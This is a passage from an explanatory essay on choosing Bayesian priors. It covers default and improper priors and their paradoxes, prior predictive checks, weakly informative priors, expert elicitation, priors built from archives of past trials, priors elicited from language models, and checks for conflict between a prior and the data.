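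The flat prior strongly favours large values of the sum of squares. In 100 dimensions there is much more volume far from the origin than near it, and the implied prior density for a sum s is proportional to s⁴⁹. A sum of 200 therefore has about 560 trillion times the prior density of a sum of 100. A very wide normal prior does not help, because it produces almost the same posterior. Charles Stein showed in 1959 that the coverage of a one-sided credible interval for the sum can fall towards zero as the number of means grows.

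Jeffreys's rule can fail in the same way. Berger and colleagues imagine a table with 1,000 categories and only three observations, two in one category and one in another. Jeffreys's prior adds half an imaginary observation to every category, or 500 in all. The two categories that contain all the data get a combined posterior probability of 0.008. Berger and colleagues instead recommend adding 1/1,000 of an observation to each category, which raises the combined probability to about 0.75. They chose this figure because it brings each category's posterior close to its reference posterior.

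### Paradoxes of infinite priors

Many default priors are improper, and the ordinary rules of probability do not always hold for them. In 1973 Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek described the marginalisation paradox. In one of their examples, which Kass and Wasserman reproduce, a process generates n random waiting times. The first k average 1/η and the rest average 1/(cη), where c is known. The aim is to estimate k, the point after which the average changes.

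One analyst uses all the waiting times, with a flat prior on η. The posterior for k turns out to depend only on the ratios z of the waiting times to the first one. A second analyst, who has only those ratios, seems to be in luck, because their distribution depends on k but not on η. The two ought to be able to agree. Let S be the sum of the first k ratios plus c times the sum of the others. Apart from constants and the prior on k, their formulas are

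first analyst: c^(n−k) / S^(n+1)

second analyst: c^(n−k) / S^n

Because the extra factor of S depends on the data, the second analyst cannot choose a prior on k that makes the two posteriors agree for all data. This conflict cannot occur with a proper prior.

In this example, the usual prior for a scale parameter, 1/η, removes the conflict. But no prior works for every question. In *Non-informative priors do not exist*, a dialogue that Irony and Singpurwalla (1997) recorded, Bernardo points out that the standard prior for a normal distribution, 1/σ, works well for the mean μ and for σ but leads to a marginalisation paradox for μ/σ. He concludes that statisticians can hope to agree on a default prior only for each quantity of interest, not for each model.

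Whether the paradox does any harm in practice is less clear. In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (2006), James Berger, an American statistician who worked with Bernardo on reference priors, gives an example in which a symmetry-based prior for a correlation leads to the paradox but still produces credible intervals with exactly the right coverage.

An improper posterior is a plainer failure, because it gives no probabilities. A standard example is a study of coaching programmes for the SAT, an American college admission test, at eight schools. The estimated effects range from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18. A common model assumes the true effects vary between schools with a standard deviation τ. The usual prior, 1/τ, has infinite total weight near τ = 0, and the data are compatible with τ = 0, so the posterior also has infinite total weight.

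Software may not reveal this. Bernardo recalls users of simulation methods who obtained "nice pictures of posterior distributions that do not exist". Cutting the prior off just above zero makes the posterior proper, but then the answer depends on where the analyst puts the cut. A flat prior on τ is a better choice and gives a proper posterior. Liu finds, though, that even the choice among reasonable priors noticeably affects how much the schools appear to differ. Statisticians often have to check model by model whether a default prior gives a proper posterior. Ramos, Achire Quispe and colleagues (2025) proved in *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution* that Jeffreys and reference priors do so for that distribution, while a third default, the maximal data information prior, does not.

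A flat prior can also mislead when the posterior is proper. Stone devised an example with a four-sided die marked a, b, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹. Someone rolls it many times and writes down the symbols in order, and adjacent symbols cancel if they are inverses. After one more roll, an analyst sees the final string and has to infer what the string was before that roll. Whatever it was, the last roll had a 1/4 chance of cancelling its final symbol. But any final string has four possible predecessors, and three of them are longer, which means the last roll cancelled a symbol. With a flat prior over strings, the analyst therefore always assigns a probability of 3/4 to a cancellation. Someone who bet on that basis would lose steadily.

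The usual justification for an improper prior is that, for any given data, its posterior is the limit of posteriors from proper priors. Stone's flat prior passes this test. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, prove that it fails a stricter one, in which the difference between the posteriors must also vanish on average over the data that the proper priors predict. For any prior with a contradiction like Stone's, that average difference stays above a fixed positive amount for every proper prior. The formal definition of reference priors already includes a version of the stricter test, so this result strengthens the case for them over improper priors in general. However, Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié also find that a prior can pass the stricter test and still have a weaker kind of inconsistency.

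### How far to trust a default

Kass and Wasserman conclude that it is "dangerous to put faith in any 'default' solution" when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters. They consider Jeffreys's rule and its variants reasonable when data are plentiful, and call the rule "the default among the defaults". The examples support these conclusions, since the choice of prior hardly matters with 1,000 trials and one unknown probability but can outweigh the data with 100 measurements and 100 unknown means.

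Berger's defence relies mainly on results. The psychiatrist Douglas Mossman wanted an interval for the probability that a patient who tests positive has a disease. This probability depends on how common the disease is, how often the test detects it and how often healthy people test positive. Berger suggested using Jeffreys's prior for each of these unknowns, drawing 10,000 random values from the posteriors and taking the middle 95% of the resulting probabilities. In simulations with samples of 20, the true value fell beyond each end of these intervals 2.2% to 2.9% of the time, close to the intended 2.5%. For a standard method based on log odds, the rates ranged from 0.03% to 4.4%. A more elaborate frequentist method was about as accurate as Berger's in two of the three settings, but Berger reports that the Bayesian intervals were shorter on average.

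Berger answers the charge that default priors are incoherent by arguing that subjective priors are not fully coherent in practice either, because experts can state only a few features of their beliefs and statisticians fill in the rest by convention. He regards the effect of the stopping plan as a minor drawback to accept in exchange for objectivity, which he thinks can only be relative to a model and a goal. He is much less tolerant of casual defaults, such as flat priors on everything or very wide priors whose settings someone adjusts until the answer "looks nice".

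In their later chapter, Berger and colleagues call attempts to define objectivity formally "generally misguided" and say that "there is no unambiguous objectivity". They want the profession to adopt priors that contain little information in some sense and perform well, especially in repeated use. This aim is easier to defend than representing ignorance, and statisticians can test whether a prior achieves it. But a prior that performs well for one quantity may perform badly for another, as the sum of squared means shows, so the analyst still has to know which quantity the prior is for.

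Recent work has not produced a universal default prior. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of methods that aim for reliable inference without a prior, finds no general consensus on which default priors are right, if any are. *Objective Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (2026) compares eight ways of assigning prior probabilities to competing models and recommends none of them for general use.

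An analyst who relies on a default prior also has to judge whether there is enough data for the prior to have little effect. Comparing the answers from two defaults is easy, but Kass and Wasserman warn that the answers may agree more because the priors are similar than because the data are strong. They write that the only completely reliable way to find out what an informative prior would change is to use one.

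## Why does choosing a prior seem to require knowledge of the subject?

Few people have an opinion about the value of a regression coefficient, which measures how strongly one variable depends on another, but many could recognize absurd data. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The Prior Can Often Only Be Understood in the Context of the Likelihood*, argue that a probability distribution becomes a prior only when an analyst pairs it with a likelihood, because only the pair predicts data. They propose judging a prior by whether it could generate the type of data the analyst expects to see, so the analyst must know enough about the subject to have such expectations.

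### Priors and the data they predict

The usual tool for this is a prior predictive check. The analyst draws parameter values at random from the prior, uses the model to simulate a dataset with those values, and repeats this many times. If a large share of the simulated datasets are impossible or very surprising, the prior or the model needs changing. The check uses no real data, but it needs a proper prior, because nobody can draw random values from an improper one.

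Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the probability p that a patient recovers. Models for probabilities often use the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], which can take any value on the whole line and so allow a normal prior. An analyst who wants to be vague might centre the prior on 0, which corresponds to p = 0.5, and give it a standard deviation of 10. But a recovery rate of 99% has log-odds of only log 99 = 4.6, less than half a standard deviation from the centre. With Φ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value,

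P(p < 0.01 or p > 0.99) = 2[1 − Φ(4.6/10)] ≈ 0.65

Suppose an analyst gives the log-odds of recovery a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Before seeing any patients, the analyst is then 65% sure that the recovery rate is below 1% or above 99%. Rates within one in a million of 0 or 1 get about as much probability as the whole range from 10% to 90%. With a standard deviation of 1.5, rates below 1% or above 99% would get only about 0.2%. Simpson (2021), in *Priors*, challenges anyone who thinks a wide normal prior on the log-odds scale is uninformative to simulate from it and explain why.

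Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, ran such a check on a model that predicts fine-particle air pollution at 2,980 ground monitors from satellite estimates, with a separate line for each region of the world. Vague priors of a kind that some statisticians recommend generated impossible concentrations. The model works with logarithms, so adding 10 multiplies a concentration by more than 20,000. Knowing that the satellites are reasonably accurate, Gabry and colleagues then centred the priors on perfect agreement between satellite and monitor. The simulated data became much more plausible, although a few values were still far higher than anyone would expect.

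A defender of default priors can reply that these simulations also depend on the likelihood, which somebody had to choose too. Simpson considers the choice of likelihood far more important than that of the prior in nearly all cases. This answers the complaint that only Bayesians rely on judgement, but it means an analysis needs more knowledge. A bad likelihood is also easier to detect from data than a bad prior. With 100 readings, the laboratory in the running example can check whether the errors look normal, but it has only one θ to compare with its prior.

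### Weak data and the sex of children

In 2007 Satoshi Kanazawa, an evolutionary psychologist, reported that beautiful parents have more daughters. He used data from a survey of about 3,000 people, whose attractiveness an interviewer had rated on a scale of 1 to 5, years before they had children. Parents with the top rating had a proportion of girls 8 percentage points higher than the other parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt set aside the concern that Kanazawa had picked the most striking of several comparisons, and asked what a Bayesian would conclude from this one.

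A flat prior on the difference gives a 99.2% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls, and a 50% probability that the difference is more than 8 percentage points. But the proportion of girls among births is stable at about 48.5%. Leaving aside selective abortion, infanticide, famine and extreme poverty, it differs by only about half a percentage point or less with ethnicity, mother's age or season of birth. Attractiveness, as rated once by an interviewer, is unlikely to matter more than those factors. The table shows how the results change when a normal prior centred on zero incorporates this knowledge.

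| Prior for the difference in girl births | Posterior mean | Probability that attractive parents have more girls |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8 points | 99% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 64% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 points | 0.007 points | 53% |

A less selective analysis of the same survey uses the whole attractiveness scale and finds a difference of 3.0 points for two steps on the scale, with a standard error of 2.7. A positive effect is still 87% probable under the flat prior, but only 58% probable under the prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. In both analyses, knowing how little sex ratios vary lowers the probability to about 60%.

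A survey of 3,000 people would be large enough to detect differences of 5 points or more, but measuring a difference of half a point with a standard error of a quarter of a point would require roughly 500,000 people. An analyst therefore needs some idea of how big the effect might be to tell whether 3,000 people are enough to make the prior unimportant. This is a problem for the advice to use default priors only when data are plentiful.

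### An estimate one standard error from zero

The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever an analyst uses a flat prior. The posterior is then a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error. If the estimate is one standard error above zero, the posterior probability that the true effect is positive is Φ(1) = 0.84, or odds of about 5 to 1. This probability equals one minus the one-sided p-value, and Greenland and Poole (2013) describe the same correspondence for weak priors in general. Yet if the true effect were exactly zero, 32% of studies would produce an estimate at least that far from zero. Gelman (2019), in *What's wrong with Bayes*, says that anyone who offers 5-to-1 bets on such results will soon go bankrupt.

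The odds are so high because a flat prior treats huge effects as no less probable than small ones. Suppose instead that true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ standard errors. For an estimate one standard error above zero,

P(θ > 0 | data) = Φ( τ / √(1 + τ²) )

If τ is 10, this probability is again 0.84. If τ is 0.5, which means most true effects are small compared with the noise, it is 0.67, or odds of 2 to 1.

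One of Gelman's readers objected that odds of 5 to 1 can be fair. In the reader's example, someone uses a micrometer to measure an object that looks about an inch long, and the reading is one inch plus one standard error. The eye cannot distinguish lengths thousands of standard errors apart, so the prior is practically flat near the reading, and a bet at 5 to 1 that the object is longer than an inch is fair. Gelman answered that a flat prior is a strong assumption because it makes very large effects quite probable. Both are right, because they are thinking of different types of measurement.

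Medical trials fall between the two. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) uses 23,747 randomised trials to estimate the distribution of true effects in units of the standard error. Its figures imply that an estimate one standard error from zero has the right sign about 76% of the time, so fair odds on the sign being right are about 3 to 1. For an estimate at the usual threshold for significance, a flat prior gives a 2.5% probability that the sign is wrong. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (van Zwet and Gelman, 2020) puts that probability at about 3% for late-stage drug trials and 9% for replications of psychology experiments. A flat prior is therefore nearly right for the drug trials but much too confident for the psychology replications, and a single study's estimate and standard error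 don't show which case applies.

In *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) call the reluctance to make restrictive assumptions the "Bayesian cringe". They argue that it leads researchers to overestimate effects and has contributed to many findings failing to replicate. The overestimation follows from the arithmetic above, but a prior cannot fix a literature that contains only significant results.

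### Hidden assumptions in complex models

In a model with one or two parameters, the analyst can inspect the prior by plotting it, but larger models can contain strong assumptions that nobody intended. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) demonstrates this with yes-or-no outcomes for 100 people, where the log-odds of a "yes" depend on several yes-or-no features of each person. Each feature's coefficient gets an independent normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which looks modest. With two features, the simulated proportion of "yes" answers varies widely, but with fifteen, most simulations give a "yes" for nearly everyone or nearly no one.

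This happens because the coefficients add up. For a person with nine of the features, the sum of nine independent coefficients, each with standard deviation 1, has a standard deviation of √9 = 3, so extreme log-odds become common. To keep the predictions moderate, the analyst has to make each coefficient's prior narrower as the number of features grows. Proper priors can therefore have unintended effects in many dimensions, as the flat prior did with 100 unknown means.

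More data will not always remove the need for such assumptions. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt discuss a common model for a quantity that varies randomly over time, such as a temperature record. In this model, σ is the size of the variations and κ determines how quickly they lose their connection with earlier values. Data from a fixed stretch of time determine only the product σ²κ, however densely they are sampled, so large, slow variations can look the same as small, fast ones. A prior that discourages fast variations therefore also discourages small ones, even with unlimited readings. An analyst who knows that the variations cannot be much slower than the whole period of observation can exclude part of the range.

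Simpson would tolerate rule-based priors in models with a few parameters, but thinks larger models almost always need some extra information to behave sensibly. One obvious objection is that no expert can supply opinions about hundreds of parameters. The statistician Christian Hennig made a related point in a comment on Mayo's *Irony and Bad Faith* (2012), writing that the knowledge available in real problems "hardly ever translates into a prior distribution in a straightforward manner".

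Prior predictive checks answer part of this objection, because they let experts judge data instead of parameters. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) recommends them because simulated data are often much easier to assess than the priors of a complex model. An expert who has never thought about a coefficient can still recognise a negative income or an impossible reaction time. Formal methods of eliciting expert opinion go further than these checks. Many different priors can predict similar data, so passing a check does not justify every detail of a prior, and experts can rule out bad priors for a large model more easily than they can pick a single good one.

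### Norton's argument from facts

John Norton, who objects to ignorance priors, also has a more general reason to doubt that any rule can replace knowledge of the subject. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he compares two inferences from "some" to "all". One is that some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do. The other is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. The first inference is secure and the second is weak, even though they have the same form.

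The difference comes from facts about the materials. Bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Norton argues that limiting the general rule to uniform kinds of thing doesn't rescue it, because without mentioning particular facts about bismuth and wax, nobody can say what "uniform" means except "the kind of thing for which the rule works". He concludes that "all induction is local" and counts Bayesian methods among the universal templates that work only where facts support them.

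This explains the earlier examples of priors well. A flat prior suits the micrometer because of facts about eyes and gauges, and it fails for the sex ratio because of facts about human births. Norton adds that such facts justify an inference whether or not the scientist knows them. A default prior can therefore be appropriate by luck, but an analyst has to learn something about the subject to know whether it is.

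*The Facts of the Matter*, a reply to Norton (2022), objects that the main disputes about induction concern its proper standards and aims, which no material fact can settle. This objection fairly limits Norton's claim, since two statisticians could agree on everything about sex ratios and still disagree about whether a test should control long-run errors or measure evidence. But it does not restore the case for a universal prior.

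No-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results related to Norton's view. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved the best-known ones in the 1990s. In a simple case, someone sees ten balls, each black or white, and has to predict the eleventh. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible sequences of eleven colours, and two match any given first ten, one ending in black and the other in white. If all sequences are equally probable, the next ball has a 1/2 chance of being either colour, so predicting the majority colour does no better than predicting the other, even after ten black balls in a row.

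The conclusion often drawn from the theorem, that no method of learning is better than any other, depends on giving every sequence the same weight. That weighting is itself a prior, and it makes learning impossible. A uniform prior on the proportion of black balls does allow learning, as it did with the coin of unknown bias. The assumption that makes learning possible can also be very general. Solomonoff's prior, for example, contains no facts about balls. The theorem also doesn't affect guarantees inside a model. In the running example, the exact coverage of the flat prior's interval follows from assuming independent normal errors of known size. The theorems prove that learning needs assumptions, but not that an expert must supply them.

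### Weakly informative priors

Many applied Bayesians settle for a weakly informative prior, which rules out absurd values but includes less information than the analyst has. Andrew Gelman introduced the idea in 2006, and Michael Evans and Gun Ho Jang defined it precisely in 2011. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) describes their definition. They start with an expert's informative prior and simulate datasets from it. A dataset conflicts with a prior if it lies far in the tail of that prior's predictive distribution. Another prior is weakly informative relative to the expert's if fewer of the simulated datasets conflict with it than with the expert's prior.

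In practice, the analyst needs to know the quantity's units, rough scale and plausible range. *Bayesian Workflow* describes a drug study with a parameter θ that the researchers expected to be about 50. They could work with log(θ/50), where 0 corresponds to θ = 50 and a change of 0.1 is a change of roughly 10% in θ, and give it a prior of moderate width. This takes little expertise, but somebody has to know that 50 is a better guess than 5,000.

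In the running example, suppose that the 100 readings are changes in body temperature, in degrees Celsius, after patients take a drug. Anyone can rule out an average change of 10 degrees, so a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 is more than wide enough, and it barely moves the estimate. An analyst who doesn't know what the readings measure can't justify even this prior. The sex-ratio study needed much more than common sense, because a layperson might think a difference of 5 points quite possible. So how much knowledge a weakly informative prior requires depends on how precise the data are compared with the size of the plausible effects.

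James Berger, who advocates objective methods, harshly criticizes casual versions of the compromise. In a 2006 reply to critics, quoted by Mayo, he complained that some people pretend to be subjectivists and then use "weakly informative" priors that objective Bayesians know to be terrible, so that "subjectivism is then being used as a shield to hide ignorance". A default prior that statisticians have tested for coverage and proper posteriors is safer than a distribution that someone copied from a manual because it looked wide.

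Simpson, who is critical of objective priors, also condemns those wide distributions, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The priors Berger attacks would often fail a prior predictive check. But Berger has a point about the lack of settled rules. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt examine the half-Cauchy, a popular prior for a standard deviation. Its tail is so heavy that about 1% of its draws exceed 50, even when the analyst has scaled the problem so that values near 1 are typical. The three admit that they have no good general recommendation for how heavy the tail should be, and suggest lighter tails for analysts who are more confident of the scale.

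## Where can the knowledge come from, and does it improve the prior?

An informative prior can be somewhat wrong and still improve an estimate. Suppose an analyst estimates a mean from data with standard error s, using a normal prior with standard deviation τ whose centre misses the true mean by δ. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the data and the prior's centre. Over repeated experiments, its average squared error is

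[s²/(τ² + s²)]² δ² + [τ²/(τ² + s²)]² s²

The first term comes from the misplaced centre and the second from noise in the data. With a flat prior the error is simply s², so the informative prior is more accurate whenever

δ² < 2τ² + s²

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) gives an equivalent condition for regression coefficients. The prior's width matters as much as its centre. If the 100 readings in the running example are changes in body temperature, s is 0.1 degrees. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees then improves the estimate if its centre is within a little over 0.4 degrees of the truth. If the standard deviation is 0.074 degrees, the centre has to be within 0.14 degrees.

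### Asking experts

Elicitation turns an expert's knowledge into a distribution. Few doctors could state a standard deviation for their beliefs about a drug, so elicitation relies on easier questions. In the widely used Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator asks for the lowest and highest plausible values, then the median and the quartiles. Asking for the limits first keeps the expert from settling too early on a best guess. Software then fits a distribution to the answers. In *A Bayesian elicitation of veterinary beliefs regarding systemic dry cow therapy*, the interviewer showed each vet the fitted curve and some probabilities it implied, then revised the curve until the vet accepted it as a fair reflection of their beliefs.

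Suppose a doctor gives a median temperature change of 0.3 degrees and quartiles of 0.1 and 0.5. The matching normal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.2/0.674 = 0.30. It implies a 16% chance that the drug lowers temperature, and the doctor can accept or reject that figure. Single readings have a standard deviation of 1, so this prior has the same weight as about 11 extra readings (1/0.30²). If the doctor had put the quartiles at 0.25 and 0.35, the prior would have the weight of about 180 readings and outweigh the laboratory's 100 readings.

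Overconfidence is therefore harmful, and it is common. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) reports lead investigators' forecasts about their own trials. On average, the investigators gave a 60% probability to a statistically significant main result, but only 43% of the trials had one. They gave a 72% probability to finishing on time, and 13% did. Their forecasts of the main result were no better than answering 50% every time, measured by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. This was a harsh test, since they were judging their own projects in a five-minute email survey that only 17% answered. The investigators could still distinguish more promising trials from less promising ones to some extent, so they had useful knowledge even though their probabilities were poor.

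Roger Cooke's "classical model" tries to correct for this by testing the experts. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity of interest, and also for calibration questions whose answers only the analysts know. These percentiles divide the possible values into four ranges, and if the expert is well calibrated, the true answers fall into them with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The accuracy score is the p-value from a test of whether the expert is well calibrated in this sense. For example, if the four ranges contain one, four, five and none of ten true answers, the expert scores about 0.68. An expert whose ranges are too narrow, so that the counts are two, three, two and three, scores 0.014. Each expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*,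 an assessment of a World Health Organization panel on foodborne disease, calls even a twofold difference in informativeness very noticeable, so the weights usually depend mostly on accuracy.

Eggstaff and colleagues tested Cooke's weights on 62 earlier elicitations, using some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combined distributions. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"*, by researchers who use the method, cites the results as support for using these weights instead of equal ones. But the results come from calibration questions, and skill at those helps only if they resemble the question of interest. Combining experts also raises a difficulty for subjectivists, because common ways of pooling produce a distribution that belongs to no real individual, as *Reconciliation of expert priors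 for quantities and events* (2023) points out.

*Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference* (Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the choice of expert changes a Bayes factor. The researchers asked six psychologists what small-to-medium effects look like in their fields. Each psychologist placed virtual chips on a grid, with more chips on the effect sizes they found more plausible, and software fitted a curve to serve as the prior. For differences between means, the peaks of these curves ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations. Stefan and colleagues then used each prior to recompute Bayes factors for 855 t-tests and 855 correlations from published research.

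Most pairs of priors favoured the same hypothesis in over 90% of the tests. The lowest rate was 77.5%, for a pair that included the psychologist who expected effects near zero. Agreement on the strength of the evidence was weaker, falling as low as 47% when "strong" meant a Bayes factor above 10 or below 1/10, though no two priors gave strong evidence for opposite hypotheses. Fitting a normal curve instead of a heavier-tailed one to the same chips hardly changed the priors. These results are reassuring, but all six psychologists were told to assume that an effect existed and was positive, and they judged a general category of effects. Priors from experts who disagree about a particular effect could differ much more.

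Experts are most useful when data will remain scarce. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials in very rare diseases* describes a meeting to set priors for a trial in children with polyarteritis nodosa, a blood vessel disease. The disease is so rare in children that treating one case every two years was enough for a specialist to count as an expert.

### Building a prior from past trials

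An archive of earlier studies can replace an expert's knowledge. A trial's z-value equals the ratio of its true effect to its standard error, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Across thousands of trials, this noise adds 1 to the variance of the z-values, so an analyst can subtract 1 to estimate the variance of the true ratios. If the z-values follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2.33, the true ratios have a standard deviation of √(2.33² − 1) = 2.1. Real archives usually need a mixture of several such distributions, but the same subtraction works for each.

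Van Zwet and colleagues did this with health care trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. They estimated that the typical trial had only a 13% chance of a significant result, given its true effect. An estimate that just reaches significance at the 5% level can be expected to overstate the true effect by a factor of 1.7. Van Zwet's group published a further analysis of 23,551 Cochrane trials in 2024. According to Patra and Jha, it found that estimates were exaggerated for the p-values researchers most often report as significant, and that the "95%" intervals for these results contained the true effect only about 90% of the time. The 95% rate applies across all trials, and selecting the significant ones favours those in which noise enlarged the estimate.

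The quality of a prior of this type depends on the archive. If researchers publish mainly their successes, the archive makes large effects look too common. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) tested the same 23,551 z-values and got results compatible with anything from no selective publication to a moderate amount.

The harder problem is that an analyst who relies on an archive instead of an expert must choose a reference class, a set of past cases to treat as similar to the new one. Van Zwet and Gelman picked out 178 placebo comparisons from phase 3 trials, the late, large tests of a treatment. In this class, the best correction for a barely significant estimate is to divide it by 1.15. In the running example, that would reduce the estimate of 0.2 to about 0.17, whereas dividing by 1.7 would reduce it to about 0.12. A new phase 3 trial belongs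 to both classes, and also to smaller ones, such as trials of similar drugs. A narrower class is more relevant but contains fewer trials, and choosing a class requires knowing which differences between trials affect the results.

Scaling effects by the standard error adds another assumption. If a laboratory quadruples its sample, the standard error halves, and so does the width of the prior for the effect itself. This makes sense if researchers plan larger studies when they expect smaller effects, but not if the laboratory used a larger sample only because it had more money.

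### Asking a language model

Since 2024, several teams have tried to get priors from language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text. The models often get the direction of an effect right. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked three models for priors on risk factors for heart disease and on the ingredients of concrete, and every suggested direction was correct. Each model produced a narrower and a wider set of priors. For heart disease, all three rated the narrower set as more trustworthy, but for two of them the wider set agreed better with the data.

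Other tests have also found the widths unreliable. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models 400 questions, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models were more accurate, but more reasoning before answering didn't consistently help. As with Cooke's experts, questions with known answers helped. Using some of them to rescale the intervals brought most of the coverage rates close to 95%. *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) elicited priors for December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities. Many of these priors conflicted so badly with the weather records that a simple model fitted to two observations predicted at least as well.

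Whether such priors are useful depends on what they replace. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, asked language models for each prior in 100 different wordings and mixed the answers. They tested the method on private records of 78 people with dementia, which the models could not have seen in training. With these priors, a statistical model for detecting urinary infections reached good accuracy more than six months earlier in the study than with a standard normal prior. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, estimated that priors from language models were worth about five observations. With 30 observations, one language model's prior gave a better estimate than a nearly flat prior in 82% of comparisons for company finances, but in only 50% for a health survey.

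Zou and Liu compared a language model's prior with tougher alternatives, default priors centred on zero, including some whose width adapts to the data. With 20 observations per problem, the language model's prior reduced prediction error on six of 18 problems by 1.7% to 7.4%, made little difference on eight, and increased error on four by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four were artificial datasets whose descriptions did not match how the data were generated, so subject knowledge could only mislead. On New York house sales from mid-2026, too recent for the model to have memorised, the prior reduced error by 5.8% with 20 sales but gave no advantage with 100.

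The gains came from knowledge of the subject. When Zou and Liu hid the names of the variables, the larger of their two models returned a standard normal prior every time. But asking repeatedly added nothing, because the errors were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across answers, wordings and different companies' models. An analyst who treated 20 answers as independent would make the prior about 4.5 times narrower without bringing it closer to the truth. A main cause of these shared errors is that the language models tend to report how a variable relates to the outcome on its own, whereas a regression coefficient measures that relationship with the other variables held fixed. For example, the number of rooms in a house may predict its price well but add little once the floor area is known.

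Most of Zou and Liu's results come from one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and much stronger models are now available, so these figures may understate the possible gains.

### Checking a prior against the data

A test for prior-data conflict works like a prior predictive check, but it uses the real data. Suppose a second doctor expects a temperature change of 0.8 degrees, with quartiles of 0.7 and 0.9, which gives the prior a standard deviation of 0.148. The predictive distribution for the average of 100 readings then has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of √(0.148² + 0.1²) = 0.18. The observed average of 0.2 is 3.4 standard deviations away, and a gap at least that large has a probability of about 0.0008. This conflict is not apparent from the posterior alone, which is centred on 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.083 and is narrower than both the prior and the likelihood, even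 though they disagree.

*Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs* (2017) uses a criterion that the statistician Nicolas Bousquet proposed in 2008. The analyst computes a posterior from a vague benchmark prior. The criterion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that posterior from the expert's prior, divided by its divergence from the benchmark prior. A value above 1 indicates that the expert's prior conflicts with the data. With a standard normal benchmark, the doctor who expected 0.3 degrees scores 0.39 and the one who expected 0.8 scores 4.6. A wider benchmark would lower every expert's score.

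The analyst can also prepare for conflict before seeing the data by using a robust mixture, which gives most of the weight to the informative prior and the rest to a vague one. Bayes' theorem adjusts the weights according to how well each part predicted the data. If the second doctor's prior starts with 90% of the weight and a standard normal with 10%, the standard normal ends with 84%, and the posterior mean is 0.23 instead of 0.39. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for elicitation, offers such mixtures. In Zou and Liu's tests on new problems, a mixture containing the language model's prior was never more than 7.5% worse than the best option.

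People who hold different priors can also use the data to compare them. Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers illustrate this in a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, using an experiment that Emily Rosa designed when she was nine. Practitioners of therapeutic touch claim to treat illness by feeling and redirecting a "human energy field". Rosa had 15 of them put their hands through a screen and guess whether her hand was above their left or right one. She chose the side by tossing a coin. The practitioners were right in 70 of 150 trials.

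If the practitioners were only guessing, the probability of exactly 70 correct answers would be 0.0467. Gronau and Wagenmakers imagine a proponent from Mars who considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. This prior gives each possible number of correct answers the same probability, 1/151, or 0.0066, so the Bayes factor in favour of guessing is 7.1. Two other proponents expect success rates above one half.

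| Proponent | Prior for the success rate | BF01, favouring guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Martian | Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 7.1 |
| Conservative | Above 0.5 and probably close to it | 5.0 |
| Optimist | Above 0.5 and most likely near 0.75 | 26.2 |

Dividing one Bayes factor by another removes the null hypothesis and compares two proponents directly. The conservative prior predicted the data about 5.3 times as well as the optimistic one (26.2/5.0). If the two were equally probable beforehand, the conservative prior now has a probability of 0.84. It predicted the data only 1.4 times as well as the Martian's prior, so 150 trials hardly separate those two.

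Gronau and Wagenmakers use the example to dispute Andrew Gelman and Christian Hennig's 2017 claim that data cannot falsify a subjective prior. They are right that data can rank priors, but a good rank does not show that a prior represents its holder's knowledge. The Martian prior gives half its probability to success rates below chance, which no believer in therapeutic touch expects. Without that half, the Bayes factor for guessing rises from 7.1 to about 17. The conservative proponent did best partly by predicting almost the same thing as the sceptic. An analyst who picks the best-ranked prior and then applies it to the same 150 trials uses the data twice. For similar reasons, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends specifying the prior before data collection.

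### Who has to know the subject

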